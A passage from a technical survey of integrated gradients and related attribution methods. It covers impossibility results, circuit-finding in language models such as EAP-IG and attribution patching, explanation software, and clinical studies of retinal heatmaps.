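With x as the only feature and a baseline of zero, IG gives x², which is positive on both sides of zero. A user at x = −2 who took the positive sign as advice to increase x would lower the score. Dividing the attribution by x minus the baseline gives x, which has the right sign everywhere except at zero. IG is continuous for a continuous function of one feature, but the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) shows that it can jump when there are more features, contrary to Fokkema and colleagues' statement that it is always continuous. IG can therefore lack both properties.

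The conflict arises only at inputs where the helpful direction switches. These can be far from the decision boundary, although *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* describes them as near it. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, the shortest way out is straight outwards, so the best advice reverses as one passes through the centre, the rejected point farthest from the boundary. Counterfactual explanations, which name the nearest input with an acceptable outcome, always provide recourse, so they have to change abruptly at the centre. Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity before recourse, since recourse is the purpose of the explanation.

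### Equally good models that disagree

The three results so far are about explaining one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when a developer retrains it. If two features are almost identical in the data, the models 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ make almost the same predictions. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG correctly gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the first model and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second.

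Caraker and colleagues prove that when equally good models order two features differently, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking agrees with each model's attributions. A stable ranking is the same for all the models. A complete ranking puts one feature of every pair first, and is unrelated to the completeness axiom. In the example, a complete ranking must put one feature first, say x₁. If it is stable, it keeps this order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies mainly on x₂. The core theorem assumes only that some models disagree. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

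The contradiction arises as soon as two models disagree, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. Caraker and colleagues describe the order of two correlated features as a coin flip, but this is accurate only if the features are interchangeable. In their simulations, the flip rate for pairs of correlated features was 16% to 19%.

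These differences limit what each remedy can achieve. Explaining each model more accurately would not make rankings stable, because the explanations may already be exact. Averaging over many models can make a ranking stable, but it does not make IG describe behaviour near the input. Recourse and continuity conflict only for some models and inputs, whereas the 2024 theorem applies at any input far enough from its baseline.

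### Querying the model directly

One way around the 2024 theorem is to state the question precisely and run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives such a test for spurious features. To check whether the output changes as a feature rises by up to δ, the user picks n values at random in that range and runs the model on each. If any output differs from the original, the user concludes that the feature matters.

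The test never raises a false alarm, so its true negative rate is 1. For the true positive rate, suppose that the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range and that its slope never exceeds L. The output then also differs from the original at every point less than ε/L away, a stretch of length 2ε/L. Each query lands there with probability 2ε/(Lδ), which gives

$$\mathrm{TPR} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

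With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, and five queries raise the success rate to about 92%. The 2024 theorem still holds for models with the same limit on the slope, so the limit does not exempt IG or SHAP.

The formula is slightly too optimistic because it assumes that the whole stretch lies inside the range. If the largest change occurs at the end of the range, only half of the stretch counts, and five queries have only a 67% chance of detecting the change. For a single feature, the values also don't need to be random. Three evenly spaced queries, at a third, two thirds and the whole of δ, always detect such a change. Every point in the range is then within 0.0084 of a query or of the original input, and a change of 0.01 cannot disappear over so short a distance.

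Testing many features together takes many more queries. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance that one query succeeds falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. The paper states that roughly 20,000 queries give a true positive rate above 90%, but its formula gives 88%, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000. The problem at the edge of the range is also far worse. If the change occurs only where all ten features reach their maximum, 20,000 random queries have only a 0.2% chance of finding it. A regular grid with three values per feature would certainly find it, but it has 59,049 points.

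A more specific question can avoid most of this computation. If a developer wants to know what happens when a whole watermark fades, the only variable is the watermark's strength, so the test for one feature applies however many pixels the watermark covers. The result doesn't show what happens when those pixels change in other ways.

The user also has to know L, which is rarely available for a large network. If the user underestimates L, the guarantee no longer holds. If the slope could reach 100 instead of 1, the test for one feature would need about 250 evenly spaced queries instead of three.

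### Restricting the models

Another option is to use only models that are simple enough to explain. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that knowing that a model is a polynomial does not help if its degree can be arbitrarily high. For any value and gradient at the input, and any finite set of outputs elsewhere, some polynomial matches them all. Limiting the model's gradients and curvature does help, as noted earlier.

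Recourse and continuity are compatible if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest accepted input is then unique and moves continuously with the applicant's data. A linear credit score meets this condition, but the picture check does not, because it accepts large positive and negative values of x and rejects those between. Fokkema and colleagues consider the restriction too severe for most uses, since adding one squared feature to a linear model can violate it.

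They also suggest explaining the model in terms of more abstract features. For the picture check, the useful feature is contrast, and the advice is always to increase it. The user still has to work out which pixels to change, and someone has to find a suitable feature for each model.

### Giving several attributions

A method can also return a set of attributions. For the picture check, it would recommend decreasing x if x is below −¼, increasing x if it is above ¼, and either if it is in between. No recommendation has to pass through zero, so the proof of the conflict no longer applies. This approach requires a definition of continuity for sets, and Fokkema and colleagues present it only as preliminary. With many features, the set may contain infinitely many directions, so the applicant would need help choosing among them.

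### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues address instability by training many models with different random seeds and averaging each feature's importance across the models. Their method, DASH, uses the average absolute SHAP value. If two features are interchangeable, their averages should be about equal, and the method reports a tie instead of an arbitrary order. The table compares DASH with a single model and with a method that ranks two features only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. The percentages show how often correlated features changed places in the ranking, with one column for each level of correlation.

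| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | All |
| DASH, 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | All |
| Confidence intervals | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 55% |

Averaging cut the flip rate by a factor of four to five but did not bring it below 1%, the figure given in the paper's summary for 25 models. Recomputing SHAP on resampled data for a single model did not help, because the variation comes from training.

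The number of models needed depends on the gap Δ between two features' average importances and the standard deviation σ of the difference from model to model. Keeping the flip rate at 5% takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, or about 120 for the closest pair of features in a breast cancer dataset. Training that many models is practical for small decision-tree models but not for a large neural network.

A less obvious drawback is that the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not the model in use. Suppose a bank's deployed model relies on income, while its retrained versions are split between income and debt. Reporting a tie between the two would mislead a customer whom the deployed model rejected. In such cases, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the deployed model's values with a warning.

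### Reporting the assumptions

The easiest remedy is to publish the assumptions along with the attribution. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. They organise their survey around five choices: how the method represents absent features, which baseline it uses, which path it follows, how it perturbs the input, and what quantity it conserves as it passes credit back through the network. For IG, the baseline and the path matter most.

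Readers also need to know which question an attribution is meant to answer. A bank could state that an attribution explains the difference between an applicant's score and that of an average applicant, and that it does not show whether a small rise in income would help. This statement is easy to add and prevents a common misreading, but an applicant who wants to know whether a rise in income would help still needs a different test.

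## Integrated gradients inside the network: neurons, connections and learned features

An attribution over pixels or words does not show which parts of the model produced the prediction, but the same integral can divide the credit among those parts. Researchers first applied it to neurons in image classifiers, and later used it to find the few components of a language model responsible for a particular behaviour. In the later work, they can check the scores by changing an internal value and recording what happens to the output.

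### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a neuron's conductance as the part of the IG attributions that flows through it. Let h₁, h₂, … be the activities of the neurons in one hidden layer, and suppose that no connection bypasses the layer. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

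Substituting this into the IG formula splits each feature's attribution among the neurons. Adding up neuron j's shares over all features gives its conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The conductances of a layer are the same shares added up in a different order, so they also sum to F(x) − F(x′).

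Computed directly, the formula needs the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images because their code scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over inputs is just the rate at which the neuron's activity changes along the path:

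$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

A program multiplies the gradient for the neuron at each step by the change in the neuron's activity since the previous step, then adds up the products over all the steps. Conductance is therefore a path method applied to the hidden layer. The hidden layer's path is usually curved, even though the inputs move in a straight line, and it can turn back.

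### Removing neurons

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on the filters of Inception. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. The layers they studied had 5,484 filters, but removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the predicted label. Removing the ten filters with the highest average gradient, a measure that ignores how active a filter is, changed the label for only 5 of 100 images.

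They also removed filters one at a time. The resulting drop in the score correlated at 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activity. They consider the higher correlation an artefact, because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient over a larger step. But gradient times activity, the simpler measure, is still the better predictor of what removing one filter does. Conductance was better at finding filters typical of a class. Classifiers that used only the top five filters were 68.9% accurate when the filters were ranked by conductance and 56.9% accurate when they were ranked by gradient times activity.

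In a network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10% of neurons whose activities had changed most from baseline and reset them to baseline. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In one layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance with ten steps, 255.3 for a single gradient and 145.7 for DeepLIFT. Conductance took 564 seconds and the single gradient took 14. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this test, since saturation can make a single gradient fail elsewhere.

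In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues averaged each neuron's conductance over the training images of a larger classifier, ResNet-152, and then set neurons to zero in order of that average. In a convolutional layer, accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, and fell less than under random removal when they removed the lowest-scoring ones first. In the second-to-last layer the order made little difference, perhaps because importance was spread evenly over the neurons.

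They repeated the test with scores for the class "lemon". Removing the lowest-scoring neurons of the convolutional layer made the network very accurate on lemons, while accuracy on the median class fell below its level under random removal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy on lemons also rises if the damaged network classifies almost every image as a lemon.

The last experiment added up only the shares from one patch of the image, a box around one of two traffic lights. Removing the top 1% of neurons for that patch made the IG map highlight the other light and raised the model's confidence from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the map.

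### Estimating the effect of an intervention

A language model contains attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons called MLPs. Each sends its output to many later components. A circuit is a small set of these components, and the connections between them, that can perform a task by itself. To find one, researchers compare how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after a clean input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and after a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet".

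Activation patching runs the model on the clean input but replaces one internal value with its value from the corrupted run. If m is the measured preference and a the internal value, the effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\bigl(\text{clean input, with } a \text{ set to } a_{\text{corrupted}}\bigr) - m(\text{clean input}).$$

An attribution here estimates an effect that has been defined in advance, so anyone with enough computing time can measure the effect and count the estimate's errors. Input attributions are harder to check because researchers disagree about what "contribution" means, and a map that looks strange may still be right.

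The measurement takes one run per component or connection, and even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, with two forward runs and one backward pass:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}\,(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Attribution patching is gradient times input with the corrupted input as the baseline, so it has the same saturation problem. Suppose the output is min(h, 1), as in the saturated network from earlier, with h = 2 in the clean run and h = 0 in the corrupted run. Patching h changes the output by −1, but attribution patching estimates 0. Using the average gradient between the two values gives the correct −1.

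If only one value changes, the integral equals the exact effect of patching it, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The 2024 impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because patching replaces the clean value with the corrupted one rather than changing it slightly.

But a separate path for every component would take more computation than patching, so practical methods move many values together, which reintroduces an error. If the output is h₁h₂, and both values are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, patching either one alone changes the output by −1. Attribution patching correctly gives −1 for each, whereas the integral along the joint path gives −½ for each. Averaging gradients along the path therefore corrects the estimate where the output is flat but can make it less accurate where components interact.

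A neuron's conductance can differ from the effect of patching it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ = x and h₂ = x(1 − x), and the output is h₁h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, h₂ rises from 0 and then returns to 0. Its conductance is −1/6, but patching it between the runs at x = 0 and x = 1 has no effect because its value is the same in both.

### Edge attribution patching

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores connections, to create EAP-IG. The method interpolates between the two inputs' word embeddings in m steps, averages the gradients at the receiving component, and multiplies the average by the total change in the sending component's output. The number of passes through the model grows with m but not with the model's depth.

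They tested EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small, where they could also measure the effect of every connection by patching it. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. However, EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the connections was closer to the measured one. EAP-IG's ranking was better only near the top, up to about the 50th connection.

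The top of the ranking matters most for a circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every connection outside the circuit carries corrupted values. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed the link from the word embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG scored highly. On a task where the model must identify who received an object, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while that of circuits found by real patching quickly passed 0.8.

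The integral also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers often use to score a patch by how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. EAP cannot use this divergence because it is at its minimum of zero at the clean input, so its gradient there is zero. The integral includes the blended inputs, where the gradient is non-zero.

Three steps were enough for these tasks, and Hanna and colleagues used five, far fewer than the 20 to 300 recommended for input attributions. They suggest that so few steps suffice either because the clean and corrupted sentences are closer together than a photograph and a black image, or because finding a good circuit does not require an accurate integral. The second explanation has some support, since averaging the gradients at just the clean and corrupted inputs did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except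 subject–verb agreement.

### Sparse features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) scored learned features instead in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. A sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus an error term. These directions are the learned features, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun".

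Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that a single gradient was accurate for most features. It underestimated the effects in the first MLP and the early layers, where averaging over ten steps improved the estimates considerably. Their version blends the internal values of one part of the model at a time, so the computation it requires also grows with depth.

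On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favors the features because each error term is a vector, which can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

Marks and colleagues also used the scores to repair a classifier meant to recognise professions from biographies. In its training data gender matched profession perfectly, and on balanced data it predicted the profession with only 61.9% accuracy. A person looked through the highest-scoring features and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as one for female-related words. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining the final layer. The improvement from switching these features off is good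 evidence that the scores had located features the classifier used.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding circuits in four language models in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They measured the faithfulness of circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections, plotted it against circuit size, and calculated the area between the curve and 1. An area of zero means that the circuits match the model's behaviour at every size.

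| Method | GPT-2, recipient of an object | Qwen, recipient of an object | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending internal values | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

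Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is best on average. Its mean distance over eleven combinations of task and model is 0.068, against 0.075 for EAP. This small advantage comes entirely from Qwen on the recipient task; over the other ten combinations, EAP is slightly ahead.

Real patching did badly on Qwen although it measures each effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also point out that it tests connections one at a time, whereas making a circuit removes thousands at once. As with redundant inputs, testing each connection alone can miss their combined effect, so even perfectly accurate estimates of individual effects can produce a poor circuit.

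Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, went back to the accuracy of the single effects. If δ is the change in a component's value and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that value, the main error of attribution patching is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta .$$

Computing this term and adding it to the estimate takes one more backward pass. For large changes, they split the path into several steps and correct each one. In their hardest setting, this beat IG with less than a third of the compute, and with equal compute it led by 1.2 percentage points. They estimate that IG takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. That figure presumably refers to a separate path for each component, since Mueller and colleagues ran both versions of EAP-IG on a model of that size. The correction relies on smooth curvature.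 In the example of min(h, 1), the second derivative at h = 2 is also zero, so a single correction leaves the wrong estimate of 0 unchanged.

Other researchers keep the single backward pass and change the backpropagation rules. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proposes one such method, GIM. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses another, RelP, as a direct replacement for IG and reports that it works well for connections between large components.

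In September 2026 the benchmark's public ranking had a new leader, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which learns a score for every component by training. Each training step draws a random circuit size, keeps the top-scoring components mostly intact, blends the others towards their corrupted values, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. The method averaged 5.6 on the ranking, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

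That ranking uses the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better and a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the measure because it has no upper limit and large circuits dominate it. They propose another that counts how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, IG was close to their method or slightly ahead, depending on the type of component, until they changed how they chose the circuit sizes.

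The two methods are also related mathematically. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal IG scores with a weighted path, minus a weighted average. Further training lets the scores reflect how components work together. Arora and colleagues argue that the 2024 impossibility theorem does not apply to their method because it is neither complete nor linear. Their better argument is that the method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

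## Use in products, model debugging and clinics

Most IG users get the method from a software package or a cloud service. The developers of that software choose the default baseline and number of steps, and their documentation is often the only guidance users read on what the attributions mean.

### Google Cloud's explanation service

Google Cloud offers three attribution methods in Vertex Explainable AI, a service for customers who run models on its platform. Its *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* recommends each for a different kind of model.

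| Method | Models it can explain | Recommended for | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley | Any model | Models without gradients, such as ensembles that include decision trees | 1 to 50 feature orders, 25 suggested |
| IG | Differentiable models, such as neural networks | Models with many features, low-contrast images such as X-rays | 1 to 100 steps, 50 suggested |
| XRAI | Image classifiers | Photographs of scenes with several objects | 1 to 100 steps, 50 suggested |

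Sampled Shapley estimates the Shapley value from a random selection of feature orders. According to Google Cloud's configuration guide, the default baseline is zero for every feature, which for photographs is a black image. Customers can supply other baselines and add SmoothGrad.

The limit of 100 steps is low for a large image classifier. Swain and Singhi's results suggest that 100 evenly spaced steps would still leave the total attribution for Inception-v3 noticeably off. The service spaces its steps by Gaussian quadrature, so its errors may differ. The advice to use IG for X-rays and XRAI for natural scenes agrees with the localisation scores reported earlier, where XRAI helped on ordinary photographs but not on retinal ones.

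Most of the warnings in Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* are sound. An attribution describes one prediction, can change significantly with the baseline, and can't show by itself that a model is fair or of good quality. But two other statements on the page are misleading. The page says that all the methods approximate the Shapley value, and do so more precisely with more steps. More steps actually bring IG closer to its own integral, which can differ from the Shapley value, as the example of min(x₁, x₂) showed. The page also says that a strong attribution, or the lack of one, shows whether the model is using a feature. In the earlier watermark example, the attribution was zero although fading the watermark slightly would have changed the score.

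Google Cloud deprecated the service on March 16, 2026 and will shut it down on March 16, 2027. It suggests open-source libraries such as SHAP and LIME as alternatives.

### Open-source libraries

The *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a research group at Google, collects many of the image methods described above, including IG, Guided IG, Blur IG, XRAI, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. It works with any machine learning framework, because the user writes a short function that runs the model and returns its gradients. It also includes the information curves that Kapishnikov and colleagues used to compare maps.

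By default, the library's smoothing function discards the signs of the gradients before averaging over 25 copies of the image, with noise at 15% of the image's range. Sarpong and Commey's objection therefore applies to the default setting, whose result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. PAIR states that the library is not an official Google product. The *Saliency Library* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists it as archived and last changed in March 2024.

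Captum, a library for PyTorch models, is still under development. The *captum* page on the package index piwheels lists version 0.1.0 in October 2019 and version 0.9.0 in April 2026. The library includes IG, DeepLIFT, conductance, SmoothGrad and a noisy version of expected gradients. Version 0.8.0 improved attribution for language model prompts, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*. The developers retired Captum Insights, a companion tool, after that version.

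Captum can run the completeness check described earlier and report the gap, although individual attributions can be wrong even when the gap is small.

Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* also explains that a zero attribution means a feature made no contribution. The page's own example shows how a user could misread this. For features that are zero or positive, the toy model's first output is

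$$F = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1) - 2x_1 - 3x_2 - 4x_3 .$$

For one of the two inputs, IG with a zero baseline gives x₁ an attribution of exactly 0, but a user would be wrong to conclude that x₁ doesn't matter to this model. As long as x₁ is below x₃ (about 0.87 here), raising it has two effects on the output that cancel. Once x₁ passes x₃, the output falls by 2 for every further unit.

### Questions that a model barely reads

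The best evidence that attributions help with debugging comes from cases where researchers used them to predict a fault and then confirmed it by running the model on new inputs. Mudrakarta and colleagues, including two of IG's inventors (Taly and Sundararajan), did this for three question-answering systems in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018).

Mudrakarta and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a system that answered questions about photographs with 61.1% accuracy. They used an empty question with the same photograph as the baseline, so the attributions explained only what the words added. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the system correctly answered "very", but few of the words had high attributions. The system still answered "very" when they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical".

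In many questions, the highest attributions went to generic words such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often received very little. To test whether nouns mattered so little, the researchers replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually had a low attribution, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The system gave the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

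They also added phrases that should not affect the answer. Some contained words with high attributions, and others, used as controls, contained words with low attributions.

| Phrase added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| "answer this for me" (control) | 49.8% |
| "tell me" (control) | 51.3% |
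| "answer this" (control) | 55.7% |
| None | 61.1% |

Together, the three phrases chosen with the help of attributions lowered accuracy to 19%, compared with 46.9% for the three controls. The test is convincing because the controls show that extra words alone do not explain most of the drop.

In the study's best-known result, the system kept more than half of its accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color" from every question. This is less striking than it sounds, because the system kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all. Most of the retained accuracy therefore came from guessing from the photograph.

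The second system, Neural Programmer, answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, much like a database query. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it chose an operation that takes the first row, which gave the right answer only because the table was sorted by gold medals. Changes to the tables, such as reordering their rows, cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 23%. Four irrelevant phrases built from words with high attributions cut accuracy to 3.3%, while control phrases left it at 27.1%.

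The third system found answers in paragraphs of text. Other researchers had already shown that adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph could fool such systems. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 of these attacks. When the added sentence left out a noun or adjective to which the system gave a high attribution, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. The attributions therefore gave some information about how the system would behave on new inputs, but far too little to predict each case.

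### Molecules that bind for the wrong reason

Chemists hope to learn from accurate models which parts of a molecule make it bind to a protein. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) tested whether this works by making up the binding rules themselves, so they knew which parts mattered. Under one rule, a molecule "binds" if it contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group. They wrote 16 such rules, used each one to label real molecules, and trained two kinds of network on each labelled set.

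Each network received two scores, one for its predictions and one for its attributions. Both are areas under a curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The attribution score measures how well IG ranks the atoms named in the rule above the other atoms.

| Rule | Network | Prediction score | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | Graph convolution | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | Message passing | 1.0 | 0.61 |
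| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | Graph convolution | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | Message passing | 0.99 | 0.60 |

A low attribution score could mean that the network had learned the wrong rule or that IG had described the network badly. To find out which, the researchers took correctly classified molecules with high attributions on the wrong atoms and made small changes there that left the rule satisfied. In one molecule, they inserted a carbon atom between the amine and the atoms with misplaced attributions, and the predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20. In another, changing one carbonyl group to a single bond lowered it from 0.97 to 0.018. They found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution score.

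These failures prove that the networks had not learned the rules, even though the researchers had trained them on equal numbers of molecules with each combination of the relevant fragments. The failures are weaker evidence that IG had marked the right atoms, since a brittle network might also fail after changes elsewhere. Equally small changes to atoms with low attributions would have tested this, as the control phrases did for the question-answering systems.

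McCloskey and colleagues also applied the method to molecules that bind to ADRB2, a real protein target, and again used an assumed rule to label the data. The network made perfect predictions on held-out molecules but predicted that some other molecules would bind even though they broke the rule. A chemist who had used its attributions to infer how binding works would have learned about the dataset's bias instead.

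Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, studied the problem in models that represent a molecule as a list of fragments. They found that attributions missed fewer of the relevant fragments when the training data also included inactive molecules with matching fragments. Attributions to irrelevant fragments came largely from correlations between fragments in the data, and correcting for them helped reveal the true rule.

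### Retinal heatmaps and expert markings

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades the disease from photographs of the eye. With a black baseline, the attributions concentrated on a few small spots that looked like lesions. Attributions were positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, so the researchers inferred that the network relied on the boundaries. They hoped specialists could use such attributions to decide whether to trust a prediction and to settle borderline cases.

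A medical heatmap may match what an expert would mark, reflect what the model relied on, or help a doctor make a better decision, and each of these needs its own evidence. The 2017 example shows only that the heatmap matched, as judged by eye. If a model relied on a label printed in the corner of the photograph, an accurate map of the model's reasoning would highlight that label instead of the areas an expert would mark.

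Systematic comparisons have found that attribution maps often match outlined lesions poorly. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* tested combinations of networks and attribution methods on retinal photographs and found considerable disagreement between the maps and the lesion outlines. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, used IG and Grad-CAM to compare the criteria networks use with those of retina professionals. When the criteria appear to differ, such a comparison can't show whether the network or the attribution method is responsible.

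Choosing an attribution method by its agreement with experts can favor one that does worse when tested against the model. On the chest scans studied by Brocki and colleagues, with absolute values, IG with a black baseline matched the experts' outlines better than expected gradients did (0.91 against 0.87) but scored lower on the erasure test (4.2 against 5.6).

Higgs and colleagues make the same point about weather and climate models, where an explanation can match a scientist's understanding of the physics and still misdescribe the network. They tested a network on the Lorenz-63 equations, which provide a physical reference. The network's attributions could differ most from that reference where its forecasts were best.

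### Do heatmaps help doctors?

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested how a model's predictions and IG heatmaps affect doctors' grading. Ten ophthalmologists used a five-level scale to grade 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. They read images without help, with a chart of the model's predicted grades, or with both the chart and an IG heatmap. The researchers compared the doctors' grades with a reference standard that specialists had agreed on.

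*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier summary of the study, covers nine doctors and 1,804 images. The last row of the table comes from this summary and gives the share of exactly correct grades for patients with the disease. The other rows come from the published version and concern moderate or worse disease.

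| Measure | No help | Model's grades | Grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| True negative rate | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Exact grade, patients with disease | 47.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |

The model's grades brought most of the benefit. Adding the heatmap raised the true positive rate by only 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely (85.1% to 89.9% with grades, 84.9% to 92.5% with heatmaps). Doctors with heatmaps matched the exact grade more often than the model alone (57.5%), but the margins of error, about 5.5 points, are again larger than the gain from the heatmap. Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases, grades with a heatmap were only as effective as grades alone.

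The heatmaps did help in some situations. Taly and colleagues list low-quality images, patients with some disease for whom the model was uncertain, and advanced cases with signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment.

Heatmaps lowered accuracy for patients without the disease (P = 0.006) and raised it for patients with the disease (P < 0.001). *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques* interprets this as doctors finding disease in healthy eyes, an effect that faded as they learned to use the maps. The doctors seem to have relied too heavily on the heatmaps. One possible cause is that software usually rescales a heatmap for display, so even a healthy eye with tiny attributions can have bright spots that resemble lesions.

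Such errors matter in screening because most patients are healthy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have moderate or worse disease. If the rates in the table are accurate, adding heatmaps to the grades would find about one more of these patients and cause about five more false alarms. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect a net benefit.

Both kinds of help made the doctors more confident but slower. They graded faster as the experiment went on in all conditions, and sped up most with heatmaps, so some of the extra time probably came from unfamiliarity. Greater confidence is a benefit only if accuracy also rises, and accuracy did not rise for healthy eyes graded with heatmaps.

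Google's announcement, *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), made the heatmaps sound more useful than they were. Sayres and Krause credit explanations with increasing accuracy and confidence, but both of their example cases compare unaided doctors with doctors who saw only the model's grades. In one case, two of three unaided doctors missed signs of sight-threatening disease, while all three who saw the grades caught them.

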